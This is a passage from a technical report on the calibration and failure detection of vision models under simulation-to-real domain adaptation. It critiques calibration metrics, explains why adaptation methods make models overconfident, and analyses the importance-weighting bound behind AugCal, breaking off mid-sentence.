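Here $g_j$ is the gap between the highest logit and the logit of rival class *j*. Suppose one image has logits of 9, 6 and 0, and another has 4, 0 and 0.

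| | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits 9, 6, 0 | 0.952 | 0.810 |
| Logits 4, 0, 0 | 0.965 | 0.787 |

The first image has one class with a logit close to the top one, and the second has two classes with logits further below it. Raising *T* gives distant classes more weight relative to close ones, so the second image loses more confidence and drops below the first. At very low temperatures, the ranking of images by confidence depends only on the gap between the top two logits, while at very high temperatures it depends on the gap between the top logit and the average logit. Neither gap is always better for identifying mistakes, which fits the finding that even the best *T* hardly helped.

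### Why better matching can come with worse ranking

According to Zhu and colleagues, a low ECE requires four right predictions for every wrong one at a confidence of 0.8, while good detection requires that right and wrong predictions not mix at any confidence level. Calibration methods usually lower confidence on all images, including the ones the model gets right. They argue that this erases information about which images are hard. In their tests, mixup and label smoothing lowered the overall ECE but raised the ECE computed on right predictions alone.

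That last measurement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ECE on right predictions is one minus their mean confidence. If a method lowered every confidence but kept their order, this ECE would rise and AUROC would stay the same. The confidence histograms are better evidence, since label smoothing made those of right and wrong predictions overlap more.

The 2024 follow-up puts the argument in terms of proper scoring rules. It splits a model's expected loss into three parts:

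$$\text{loss} = \text{calibration loss} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

Calibration loss measures the mismatch between the scores and the actual frequencies. Grouping loss arises when images with the same score have different true probabilities, and irreducible loss comes from images whose class even a perfect model couldn't predict with certainty. If the image fully determines whether each prediction is correct, the constant model's loss is all grouping loss, while the two-level model's is all calibration loss. The follow-up argues that label smoothing lowers calibration loss and raises grouping loss. Its evidence is the number of images with a confidence near 0.95, which doesn't directly measure how much their true probabilities differ.

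### Evidence that both can improve

Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy that improves both calibration and the detection of wrong predictions, and they don't claim that the two goals conflict in principle. They train the network towards a flat minimum, a setting of its weights where small changes barely raise the loss. They reason that a correct prediction that stays the same under such changes must have a wide margin over the other classes. The method combines two existing techniques. One computes each training step at slightly perturbed weights, chosen to maximize the loss, and the other averages the weights from many points late in training.

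With ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, the 2023 paper reports that AUROC rose from 90.8 to 93.8 per cent and ECE fell from 4.14 to 0.50. On CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 85.0 to 87.2 and ECE fell from 15.7 to 3.4. Weight averaging alone didn't always improve both. For the wide network on CIFAR-100, it raised AUROC from 87.8 to 89.2 but also raised ECE from 7.2 to 7.6. The paper also reports that in ordinary training, AUROC fell during the last phase while test accuracy was still rising. Flat minima largely prevented this fall in AUROC.

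The closest test to a simulation-to-real shift in these experiments uses photographs artificially corrupted with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage at five strengths. In the follow-up, ordinary training's AUROC fell from 90.1 per cent on clean CIFAR-10 images to 79.9 on corrupted ones. With flat minima, AUROC was still higher on corrupted images but fell almost as much, from 94.1 to 85.2. Neither study includes segmentation or adaptation to unlabelled real images.

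Ao and colleagues argue that calibration can help detect wrong predictions in certain tasks if the method also corrects underconfidence. Their method extends temperature scaling by giving each class its own temperature, higher for overconfident classes and lower for underconfident ones. They tested it on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, by removing the images with the most uncertain predictions and measuring accuracy on the rest. Only their method and ordinary temperature scaling beat the uncalibrated model. Label smoothing started with the highest accuracy but fell behind once they had removed 5 per cent of the images.

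The two groups therefore agree about label smoothing and disagree about temperature scaling. They may disagree because Ao and colleagues rank images by the entropy of all the class probabilities rather than by the highest probability. Their evidence is also more limited. They plot curves for single models but report no AUROC or AURC values and no measure of variation between training runs.

The argument about underconfidence is sound in a different setting, where a system compares confidence with a threshold fixed in advance. An underconfident model then sends too many correct predictions to human experts. The 2024 follow-up gives the best rule for such a system: if a mistake costs 1 and handing over a prediction costs *c*, hand over any prediction whose probability of being right is below 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9. The constant model hands over everything, at a cost of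 0.1 per prediction. The two-level model hands over nothing, so its mistakes cost 0.2 per prediction, despite its perfect ranking. A threshold of 0.97 would reduce that to 0.02, but finding it requires labelled real images. Without them, a team can still check a fixed share of predictions, starting with the least confident, which requires only good ranking.

### Problems with the detection scores

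Two different scores share the name PRR. In the original version, a person corrects the rejected predictions, so even random rejection lowers the error steadily, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) points out. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), which tests language models, instead tracks the average quality of the remaining predictions, which random rejection leaves unchanged on average. The ten predictions that score 75 on the original version score 84 or 85 on this one, depending on the value assigned to average quality when no predictions remain. PRR values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

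Ties in confidence can also distort PRR. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) keeps tied answers in the order they appear in the data. Under that rule, the constant model would get a perfect PRR if all its mistakes came last. Very overconfident vision models can produce many ties, because standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds confidence to exactly 1 when the top logit exceeds the others by more than about 17. Averaging PRR over random orders of the tied predictions avoids the problem.

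The same paper warns about the precision-recall curve, another common way to score detection. Joining its points with straight lines can overstate the area under the curve. For a constant score, this gives an area of (1 + error rate)/2, when the correct area is the error rate. The constant model, with its 20% error rate, would get 0.6 instead of 0.2.

AURC is very sensitive to the most confident mistakes. On a test set of 10,000 images, a mistake at the top of the ranking adds about 14 times as much to AURC as one in the middle. Ten mistakes at the top add 7.9 thousandths, nearly as much as the whole AURC of ordinary training in the CIFAR-10 table above. If annotators mislabelled those ten images and the model classified them correctly, its AURC still rises by this amount. PRR uses a different area, in which a mistake at the top counts only about twice as much as one in the middle.

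Unequal class sizes can hide poor ranking as well. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves for Classification* (2023) found that curves of accuracy against rejection don't suit imbalanced data, and proposed plotting precision and recall instead. Street scenes are heavily imbalanced. Suppose 90 per cent of pixels are road, which a model labels with 0.99 confidence and 99 per cent accuracy. The other 10 per cent are traffic signs, which it labels with 0.7 confidence and 70 per cent accuracy. If it never confuses the two groups, the model is perfectly calibrated and its PRR over all pixels is about 70, close to the 68.9 of the pseudo-label model. But that score comes entirely from signs being harder than road. Within either group, the PRR is 0, so the model's confidence doesn't help identify which signs it got wrong.

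## Why confidence runs too high on real images

Three causes together make confidence too high on real images. Training on simulated images makes the logits large. Testing the model on real images then lowers its accuracy much more than its confidence. Finally, adaptation raises confidence on the real images without labels to check which predictions are right.

### Training keeps enlarging the logits

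Cross-entropy loss falls as the logits grow, provided that mistakes are rare enough. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) contains a condition that shows how rare. When the logits have the size that gives the lowest loss,

$$\sum_i z_{i,y_i} = \sum_i \sum_k p_{i,k}\, z_{i,k}$$

The left side adds up the logits of the true classes. The right side averages each pixel's logits, weighted by the predicted probabilities, and adds up these averages. Scaling up all the logits lowers the loss if the left side is larger, and scaling them down lowers it if the right side is larger.

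Suppose a model gives some pixels logits of 4 for road, 1 for sidewalk and 0 for building. The average logit, weighted by the predicted probabilities, is 0.936 × 4 + 0.047 × 1 = 3.79. Scaling the logits up lowers the loss if the true class's logit averages more than this, and scaling them down lowers it if the true class's logit averages less. If every such pixel is road, the true class always has the largest logit, so scaling up lowers the loss however large the logits already are. If 20 per cent are really sidewalk, the true class's logit averages only 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4. The loss is then lowest when all the logits are divided by about 1.55, which reduces the confidence from 0.936 to 0.82. At the original scale, the two averages are equal when about 7 per cent of the pixels are sidewalk.

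A large network makes very few mistakes on its simulated training images, so the logits keep growing. Penso and Goldberger (2024) explain in *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy* that a network can overfit the negative log-likelihood without making more classification errors. Its accuracy on new images can therefore hold steady or improve while its probabilities get worse.

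The same paper measures how much of the problem this causes on Office-Home, a dataset of pictures of everyday objects in 65 classes and four styles: art, clip art, product photographs and ordinary photographs. For one adapted model on nine pairs of styles, the best temperature averaged 1.87 for held-out source images and 2.86 for target images. The logits were thus too large even for new images in the source style, but target images needed a larger correction.

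On VisDA, the test with simulated and real objects, three adapted models had an average adaptive ECE of 31.6 per cent on real images. A temperature fitted on simulated images lowered it to 22.9 per cent, and one fitted on labelled real images lowered it to 2.0 per cent. Overconfidence that already shows on simulated images therefore accounts for roughly 30 per cent of the calibration error that a temperature can remove, and the rest appears only on real images.

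### Accuracy falls further than confidence

Large logits cause little overconfidence when a model is almost always right. Office-31, another set of object pictures, includes webcam photographs and photographs from a better camera. Wang and colleagues left adaptation between these two sets out of one comparison because it was too simple. For this adaptation, Penso and Goldberger's uncorrected models had an adaptive ECE of 0.9 to 2.9 per cent. When the same methods adapted models from either set to Amazon product pictures, the adaptive ECE was 23 to 30 per cent.

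Wang and colleagues' results on Office-Home show how confidence changes as accuracy falls. They trained models on art images and used CDAN, an adversarial method, to adapt them to each of the other three styles. Expected calibration error (ECE) is never smaller than mean confidence minus accuracy, so accuracy plus ECE is an upper limit on mean confidence. All figures are in per cent.

| Target images | Accuracy | ECE | Upper limit on mean confidence |
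|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 49.4 | 40.2 | 89.6 |
| Product photographs | 68.4 | 26.4 | 94.8 |
| Ordinary photographs | 75.5 | 17.8 | 93.3 |

If a model is overconfident in every bin, which is likely to be nearly true with errors this large, its mean confidence equals the limit. On that assumption, confidence varies by about 5 points across the three targets while accuracy varies by 26, so a model that was right half the time was almost as confident as one that was right three times out of four.

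These models had already adapted to their targets, so the table mixes the effects of the shift with those of adaptation. Li and colleagues give a cleaner comparison for segmentation. They trained the same type of transformer network on source images alone or on labelled target images, and tested both on the target. On Cityscapes, the ECE was 21.0 per cent after training on GTAV and 6.3 per cent after training on real labels. For a shift from clear weather to fog, night, rain and snow, the figures were 32.7 and 12.6. Both networks learn by cross-entropy, so logit growth affects both, but the error is about three times as large when the test images look unfamiliar. (ECE doesn't give the direction of the gap.)

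Correcting a model's confidence before the data shifts doesn't reliably help. *Pseudo-Calibration* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 evaluation by Ovadia and colleagues in which established calibration methods failed to keep models calibrated after the shift.

Confidence can rise as inputs become less like the training data. Hein and colleagues showed this in 2019 for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and return positive inputs unchanged. Such a network computes a linear function within each region of its input space. If we multiply an image's values by a growing factor α, the scaled image eventually stays within one region, where the gap between two logits generally grows linearly with α. For example, with two classes and a gap of 0.5α, the confidence is 0.73 at α = 2 and 0.99995 at α = 20.

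This result probably explains little of the overconfidence on street photographs, because pixel values have fixed limits and a photograph can't be arbitrarily far from the training images. The argument also doesn't cover transformers, which aren't piecewise linear. A simpler explanation is that the network can only score the classes it was trained on and has no output for inputs unlike its training data. A sidewalk with the texture of asphalt can produce the same large road logit as a simulated road.

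### Entropy minimisation

Entropy measures how evenly the predicted probabilities are spread over the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability. Entropy minimisation adds the average entropy of the predictions on real images to the loss. For two classes, let *p* be the probability of the predicted class and *z* the gap between the two logits. The entropy and its gradient are

$$H = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p) \qquad\qquad \frac{dH}{dz} = -p(1-p)\,z$$

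At *p* = 0.7, the gap is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847 and the gradient is −0.21 × 0.847 = −0.178. Because the gradient is negative, gradient descent widens the gap. If it updated the gap directly with a step size of 1, the confidence would reach 0.74 after one step and 0.94 after ten.

Training with true labels leaves a calibrated prediction unchanged on average. The cross-entropy gradient on the same gap is −0.3 if the prediction is right and +0.7 if it is wrong. If 70 per cent of such predictions are right, the average gradient is 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. The entropy gradient is −0.178 whether the prediction is right or wrong, so minimising entropy makes the calibrated prediction overconfident. This gradient is largest in magnitude at a confidence of about 0.82 and shrinks towards zero as confidence approaches 1.

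The method can still improve accuracy, because the network can also lower the entropy by moving the boundary between two classes to where few real images lie, which can correct some predictions.

According to Chattopadhyay and colleagues, entropy minimisation is based on the assumption that models trained only on source images are underconfident on target images, because their predictions there have high entropy. High-entropy predictions can still be overconfident, however, if their accuracy is lower than their confidence. The entropy term had a weight of only 0.001 in their experiments, but its effect is less negligible than that suggests, because the cross-entropy gradient on well-fitted simulated pixels is also close to zero.

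Rai, Thakur and colleagues (2025) argue in *Label Calibration in Source Free Domain Adaptation* that the entropy term may cause overconfidence when the source data are scarce or very different from the target data. Their loss also includes a term that favours an even spread of predictions over the classes. This stops the network from putting every image into one class, but it does not identify which predictions are wrong.

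Penso and Goldberger's results include a partial test, because they adapted models with both DANN, a basic adversarial method, and a variant called DANN+E. Models adapted with DANN+E had a higher adaptive ECE on Office-Home (30.0 against 24.0 per cent), Office-31 (14.1 against 12.6) and DomainNet, a larger set of object pictures (18.8 against 13.6), but a slightly lower one on VisDA (31.8 against 33.2). The paper doesn't define the "E", which may refer to weighting images by their entropy rather than minimising it, so the comparison is only weak evidence about entropy minimisation.

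### Hard pseudo-labels

A hard pseudo-label assigns all the probability to the class the model already favours. For the prediction of 0.7, the gradient is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, whether or not the class is right. A soft pseudo-label keeps the probabilities at 0.7 and 0.3, so the gradient is zero if the network being trained already gives those probabilities.

Li and colleagues compared the two on GTAV to Cityscapes with DAFormer, a self-training method for transformers:

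| Pseudo-labels | mIoU | ECE (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 68.3 | 12.6 |
| Soft | 61.3 | 8.6 |
| Both | 68.6 | 10.5 |

With soft labels, mIoU fell by 7 points, which alone would tend to raise an overconfident model's ECE. ECE instead fell by about a third, so the model must have become much less confident. This is the most direct evidence that hard labels themselves raise confidence.

Li and colleagues conclude instead that the drop in mIoU shows that the network isn't calibrated. They argue that soft labels from a perfectly calibrated network would be equivalent to hard labels on average. But their proof treats a hard label as a random draw from the true class probabilities, when it is always the most probable class. For a pixel with true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the hard label is the first class every time, not 70 per cent of the time. The two kinds of label therefore differ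 even under perfect calibration. The drop could also be due to the zero gradient that soft labels produce when the student already agrees with its teacher.

Occasional errors can become permanent because the student learns from the teacher's labels and the teacher is then updated from the student. In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' setup, each training step averages the two networks' weights, with 99.9 per cent of the average coming from the teacher and 0.1 per cent from the student. After about 700 steps, half of the teacher's original weighting has been replaced, and training lasts 40,000 steps. That leaves ample time for an error the student learns from the teacher to pass back into the teacher's weights and reappear in its labels.

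Suppose a group of sidewalk pixels look alike to the student, but the teacher labels 70 per cent of them sidewalk and 30 per cent road, depending on their surroundings. The student fits the average and gives each pixel a 0.7 probability of being sidewalk. Once the teacher has been updated to match the student, it labels them all sidewalk, which removes the errors, and further training pushes the confidence towards 1. If the teacher had instead labelled only 40 per cent of the pixels sidewalk and the rest road, the same process would make every label wrong, also with a confidence near 1.

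If nine of ten equal-sized groups are of the first kind and one is of the second, self-training raises accuracy from 67 to 90 per cent. If the model was initially 85 per cent confident on every pixel, its ECE falls from 18 to about 10 per cent, but its confidence on mistakes rises from 85 to nearly 100 per cent. Self-training can therefore make a model more accurate and better calibrated overall while also making it more confident when it is wrong.

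Two features of current methods may strengthen this effect. The pseudo-label method HRDA gives a real image more weight when more of its pixels exceed a confidence threshold, so the weight rises with confidence even if the labels haven't improved. MIC, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues add to all their adaptation methods, masks 70 per cent of the image. The student model's loss is higher when its predictions for masked areas have low confidence, even though low confidence may be reasonable when so little of the image is visible.

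Hu and colleagues plot error rate and negative log-likelihood over one training run, in which they adapted a model from art to clip art with ATDOC, a self-training method. The error rate on target images fell, but the negative log-likelihood on the same images eventually rose. A developer with labelled validation images from the target could see that rise and stop training earlier. Chattopadhyay and colleagues have no target labels, so they use the model from the last training step.

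### Adversarial alignment

Adversarial methods train the main network until a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish the features of simulated images from those of real ones. If this fully succeeds, the two sets of features have the same distribution. The last layer has learned to produce large logits from the features of simulated images, so real images with matching features also get high confidence.

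Real vans can end up among simulated cars without making the discriminator's task any easier, because it doesn't test whether an image's features match its class. A perfect match between the two distributions can even force errors. Suppose half of the simulated images show cars but only 40 per cent of the real ones do. Matching then gives half of the real images car features, so at least 10 per cent of all real images have car features without showing a car, and the model will be confident about these too.

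CDAN could in theory also add to overconfidence on real images, but Penso and Goldberger's results don't bear this out. Its discriminator receives the predicted class probabilities as well as the features. If these probabilities are sharper on simulated images than on real ones, the discriminator can use the difference, and the main network can remove it by sharpening its predictions on real images. If this mattered much, CDAN should be worse calibrated than DANN. In tests of the "E" versions of both methods, CDAN+E had the higher adaptive ECE on Office-Home (31.3 against 30.0 per cent), but DANN+E had the higher one on Office-31, DomainNet and VisDA.

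### Does adaptation make calibration worse?

Wang and colleagues conclude that adaptation raises accuracy but worsens calibration. They compared unadapted models with several adaptation methods on 12 pairs of styles in Office-Home, and both accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) were higher after adaptation. They found the same pattern on four Office-31 tasks and on a 1,000-class shift from photographs to sketches. The paper plots these comparisons but doesn't tabulate the values for the unadapted models.

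Li and colleagues found the opposite for segmentation. The table gives their scores before and after adaptation. They used DAFormer for the first three shifts and CAFA, a method for microscope images, for the last.

| Shift | ECE (per cent) | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTAV to Cityscapes | 21.0 → 12.6 | 1.72 → 0.91 | 0.63 → 0.35 |
| SYNTHIA to Cityscapes | 27.1 → 18.7 | 2.47 → 1.69 | 0.71 → 0.44 |
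| Clear to bad weather | 32.7 → 22.8 | 3.32 → 1.96 | 0.74 → 0.54 |
| Rat to human cells | 20.7 → 14.0 | 0.83 → 1.40 | 0.62 → 0.29 |

Adaptation improved all three measures on the three driving shifts. One table in the paper gives DAFormer's ECE on GTAV to Cityscapes as 22.9 per cent, which would mean that adaptation made it worse. This is probably a copying error, because three other tables give 12.6 and the main results list 22.9 for a different method, DACS. On the cell images, ECE fell but NLL rose by two thirds. A few extremely confident mistakes can dominate NLL, so the adapted model was probably right more often but far more confident in some of its mistakes.

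This part of the dispute is due entirely to the choice of measure. Li and colleagues' results are compatible with the claim by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, which is about mistakes. On GTAV to Cityscapes, the more accurate of their two adapted transformers had the lower ECE but was more confident in its mistakes. With an older convolutional network, pseudo-labels again gave a lower ECE than entropy minimisation (3.52 against 4.93 per cent) but a higher IC-ECE, which is calculated only on mistakes (78.9 against 70.1 per cent).

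The choice of metric doesn't explain why Wang and colleagues disagree with Li and colleagues, since both use ECE. Part of the difference may come from how they average it. Li and colleagues give every class equal weight, and DAFormer samples images with rare classes more often. If adaptation helps rare classes most, averaging over classes shows a larger improvement than averaging over pixels would. That could exaggerate the fall in ECE, but it is unlikely to explain why NLL and the Brier score fell by almost half on GTAV to Cityscapes.

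A more promising explanation is that the outcome depends on how much accuracy there is to gain. When a model is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so adaptation raises ECE if it adds more confidence than accuracy. For example, if adaptation raises mean confidence from 75 to 93 per cent and accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent, ECE rises from 15 to 23 per cent. Once confidence is close to 100 per cent, however, it can barely rise, so almost any further gain in accuracy lowers ECE.

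Wang and colleagues' tables give stronger evidence for a rise in expected calibration error (ECE) between unadapted and adapted models than for a steady trade-off between accuracy and calibration. Among adapted models, higher accuracy didn't always come with higher ECE. MDD, which they describe as the state of the art, had an average ECE of 23.0 per cent over the 12 Office-Home tasks, against 27.9 for CDAN and 28.8 for an older method, MCD. On VisDA, MDD had a higher ECE than MCD, at 30.5 per cent against 25.7.

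The studies also differ in their adaptation methods. Wang and colleagues mostly tested methods that match the features of the two sets of images, while Li and colleagues' driving results all come from self-training. To separate the effect of the method from that of the task, researchers would need to run both kinds of method on the same data, with an unadapted model for comparison. VisDA, a simulation-to-real test that many groups already use, would suit this. But in their tables, Wang and colleagues, Penso and Goldberger, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues report VisDA calibration errors only for adapted models.

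Confidence on mistakes may rise because adaptation makes the model more confident in its errors, or because it corrects the least confident errors and leaves the others. Suppose half of a model's mistakes have a confidence of 0.60 and half have 0.87, so that the OC is 0.735, the value for the unadapted model on Cityscapes. If adaptation corrects the first half and changes nothing else, the OC rises to 0.87. Comparing the adapted and unadapted models' confidence on pixels that both get wrong would show how much of the rise comes from greater confidence in the same errors. The experiment with soft labels suggests that some of it does, because changing only the form of the pseudo-labels changed the calibration so much.

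### Stronger networks and other training images

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested each adaptation method with a convolutional network (ResNet-101) and a transformer. They measured accuracy as mean intersection over union (mIoU) for adaptation from GTAV to Cityscapes, and as mean class accuracy for VisDA.

| Adaptation method | Network | Accuracy | ECE | OC | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation, Cityscapes | Convolutional | 47.8 | 4.9 | 75.8 | 48.9 |
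| | Transformer | 65.7 | 5.3 | 82.8 | 45.9 |
| Pseudo-labels, Cityscapes | Convolutional | 64.1 | 3.5 | 86.5 | 63.2 |
| | Transformer | 75.6 | 2.9 | 89.7 | 68.9 |
| Adversarial, VisDA | Convolutional | 81.0 | 14.3 | 82.8 | 46.9 |
| | Transformer | 92.5 | 7.7 | 89.1 | 63.8 |

In all three pairs, the transformer is more accurate than the convolutional network but assigns higher confidence to its mistakes. Except with entropy minimisation, it also has a lower ECE and a higher PRR, so its mistakes are still easier to pick out. The convolutional network's accuracy on VisDA is about 6 points below the published figure for the same method, so that comparison may overstate the transformer's advantage.

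All these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so the table compares designs rather than amounts of pretraining. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also found consistent differences in calibration between families of networks, even after temperature scaling. Foundation models such as DINOv2 greatly raised accuracy without real labels in the 2025 and 2026 results, but those results are mIoU scores, which depend only on the predicted classes. They don't show whether the remaining mistakes are any less confident.

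Better training images should narrow the gap between accuracy and confidence on real photographs, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that they do. For unadapted models tested on Cityscapes, the ECE was 21.0 per cent after training on GTAV and 27.1 per cent after training on SYNTHIA, another simulated street dataset. Adaptation lowered both figures but left them 6 points apart. Image quality may not be the only reason for the difference, because SYNTHIA has 9,400 images to GTAV's 24,966 and its scores cover 16 classes instead of 19.

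None of these calibration studies trained a model on images from a generative model. More realistic images would reduce the shift, but the logits would still grow during training, and hard pseudo-labels would still raise confidence. Generated images also don't always match their intended labels. These wrong labels could limit confidence if the network can't memorise them, because a high enough error rate on the training images stops the logits from growing.

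## Can calibration learned on simulated images carry over to real ones?

Without labels for real images, developers can train a model to be calibrated only on simulated ones. Chattopadhyay and colleagues do this with AugCal, which uses strongly augmented simulated images. They support the method with an upper bound on the calibration loss on real images, which depends on the calibration loss on simulated images and the difference between simulated and real images. Both quantities matter, but several steps of the argument fail or prove less than they seem to. The objections and worked examples below are this report's own unless credited to a named paper.

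### The argument step by step

The argument starts from an assumption called covariate shift: the images differ between source and target, but the labelling rule doesn't. With S for source and T for target,

$$P^T(x) \neq P^S(x) \qquad\qquad P^T(y \mid x) = P^S(y \mid x)$$

If a game and a camera could produce the same picture, its correct label would have to be the same in both cases.

The next step uses importance weights. The weight of an image is $w(x) = P^T(x)/P^S(x)$, or how many times more likely the image is in the target than in the source. Suppose 80 per cent of the simulated images show sunny streets and 20 per cent show shaded ones, while the real images are half and half. Sunny images then have a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and shaded images have a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If a model's loss is 0.1 on sunny images and 0.3 on shaded ones, its average loss is 0.14 on the source and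 0.20 on the target. Weighting the simulated images gives the target figure without any real labels: 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.20. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}_T[L(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_S[w(x)\,L(x,y)]$$

*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (Pampari and Ermon, 2020) states this as a theorem about calibration losses. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies language models that grade answers, proves it for losses computed on one example at a time, such as the Brier score.

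Chattopadhyay and colleagues then apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, and the AM–GM inequality, by which the arithmetic mean of two non-negative numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean.

$$\mathbb{E}_S[wL] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]\;\mathbb{E}_S[L^2]} \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_S[w^2] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_S[L^2]$$

In the street example, the three expressions are 0.200, 0.202 and 0.794.

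The mean squared weight measures how far apart the two sets of images are. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that it equals

$$d_2(P^T \,\|\, P^S) = \sum_x \frac{P^T(x)^2}{P^S(x)} = 2^{D_2}$$

where $D_2$ is the Rényi divergence of order 2, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If source and target are identical, $d_2$ is 1. It is 1.56 for the streets, and it grows as typical target images become rarer in the source.

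The final bound on the target loss is therefore half of $d_2$ plus half the mean squared source loss. Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that a suitable augmentation reduces $d_2$ by making simulated images more like real ones, while a calibration loss reduces the source term. They assume that training can bring the source calibration loss close to zero with or without augmentation.

### Whether simulated and real images overlap

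The weighting formula fails if the target contains images that the source never produces, because reweighting the source images cannot supply the missing ones. For such images the weight is infinite, and so is $d_2$. The bound is then still true but infinite, so it does not limit the loss.

Raw images from a game and a camera probably overlap very little. *CyCADA* (2017), a method that redraws GTAV images in the style of Cityscapes, had to make the colours much less vivid and smooth out the rough, blemished roads. Many small differences like these add up. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) shows that assuming two groups overlap becomes very demanding when each case has many variables. For independent features, the values of $d_2$ multiply, so a thousand features, each with a $d_2$ of only 1.01, have a combined $d_2$ of about 21,000. The segmentation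 models in the AugCal experiments take crops of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, or about 3 million colour values, although neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

$d_2$ can be infinite even when two distributions overlap everywhere. Cortes and colleagues show that for two bell curves, $d_2$ is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than 0.71 times the target's. In their experiment, a classifier trained with the correct weights learned well when this ratio was 0.75, but at 0.3 its error was still near 50 per cent after 5,000 examples. If brightness followed a bell curve in both simulated and real streets, but its standard deviation was half as large in the simulated ones, $d_2$ would be infinite even though every level of brightness was possible in both.

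Weighting works when the source and target data overlap well. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) tested it on recorded robot movements, varying the strength of the shift. The method predicts a range that should contain the true outcome 90 per cent of the time. Under the strongest shift, ranges calibrated on unweighted source data contained it only 55.0 per cent of the time. This rose to 91.0 per cent with the true weights and 90.9 per cent with weights estimated from data. However, the ranges became wider, and the effective amount of calibration data fell as a few examples took most of the weight. As a rule of thumb, *n* weighted images are equivalent to about $n/d_2$ unweighted ones. With a $d_2$ of 21,000, all 24,966 GTAV images would be equivalent to about one.

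AugCal never computes any weights, so this loss of data doesn't affect its training, but its bound still requires $d_2$ to be finite. One could defend the bound by applying the argument to the network's internal features instead of the pixels. The loss depends on an image only through these features, $d_2$ is never larger for features than for images, and many adaptation methods bring simulated and real features closer together. Pampari and Ermon estimate their weights from features for similar reasons.

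After adaptation, the labelling rule must be the same in both domains for equal features, which is a stronger assumption than covariate shift between images. If adaptation gives some real vans the features of simulated cars, those features always belong to cars in the simulated data but sometimes to vans in the real data. Matching the features more closely can therefore increase overlap between the domains while breaking the covariate shift assumption.

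The assumption that simulated and real images are labelled by the same rule is doubtful even for raw images, because datasets seem to follow different labelling conventions. Researchers can't easily check whether GTAV and Cityscapes share a rule, because hardly any image could have come from both.

### Why the final bound is never below one half

Cortes and colleagues show that the variance of the importance weights is $d_2 - 1$. A variance can't be negative, so $d_2$ is at least 1 and the final bound is at least 0.5. The pseudo-label model's measured ECE on Cityscapes is about 0.03. A bound this far above the measured errors can't explain differences between them. For example, if an augmentation lowered the bound from 0.9 to 0.8, the actual loss could still rise from 0.03 to 0.05.

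Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite a derivation by Wang and colleagues, who use the same two inequalities for a different purpose, to limit the bias that comes from estimating the weights. Their first term therefore contains the error in the estimated weights, which can fall to zero, unlike the weights themselves in AugCal's first term.

The Cauchy–Schwarz form is more informative because it multiplies the two quantities instead of adding them. With a $d_2$ of 2 and a root-mean-square source loss of 0.02, it limits the target loss to 0.028, while the final bound gives 1.0. Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that reducing the calibration loss on the source is necessary but not sufficient, but their claim of insufficiency comes from the looser second inequality. In the Cauchy–Schwarz form, a source loss of zero would be sufficient for any finite $d_2$, and augmentation would be unnecessary.

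Augmentation still has a role if the source loss is small but not zero. With a root-mean-square loss of 0.02 and a $d_2$ of 100, the Cauchy–Schwarz limit is 0.2. A small nonzero loss is the realistic case, because the expectation in the bound covers every image the simulator could produce, not only the training images. A network can fit its training images almost perfectly and still be overconfident on new ones from the same simulator.

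### Errors that cancel within a batch

The derivation requires a loss for each image, but DCA, the loss that Chattopadhyay and colleagues prefer, is computed over a batch. It is the absolute difference between the batch's mean confidence and its accuracy, so overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others.

Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 on every image. Half of the simulated images are easy and half are hard, but all the real images are hard.

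| Images | Share of source | Share of target | Weight | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Hard | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Accuracy on the source is 0.9, so the gap and the ECE are both zero there. On the target, the gap is 0.1. The value of $d_2$ is 0.5 × 0² + 0.5 × 2² = 2, so there is no problem with overlap, and the labelling rule is the same in both. Putting the source gap into the Cauchy–Schwarz form limits the target gap to √(2 × 0) = 0, but the target gap is actually 0.1. The final bound gives 1, which holds only because it is so loose.

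Pampari and Ermon give a similar example with synthetic data from two bell-shaped distributions. After they calibrated a classifier's probabilities on the source data, 70 to 80 per cent of source points with a predicted probability of 0.7 to 0.8 were positive, but nearly all target points in that range were positive. Repeating the calibration with the true importance weights gave results close to those from calibrating on labelled target data.

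An exact formula shows when calibration carries over. Let $g(x)$ be the model's confidence on an image minus its probability of being right there. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_T[g] = \mathbb{E}_S[g] + \mathrm{Cov}_S(w, g)$$

The covariance is positive if the model is more overconfident on the simulated images most typical of the target. In the table, the source gap is 0 and the covariance is 0.1. The covariance is probably positive too when the shift is from simulated to real images, because accuracy falls on unfamiliar images while confidence hardly changes.

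Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the covariance gives a better bound:

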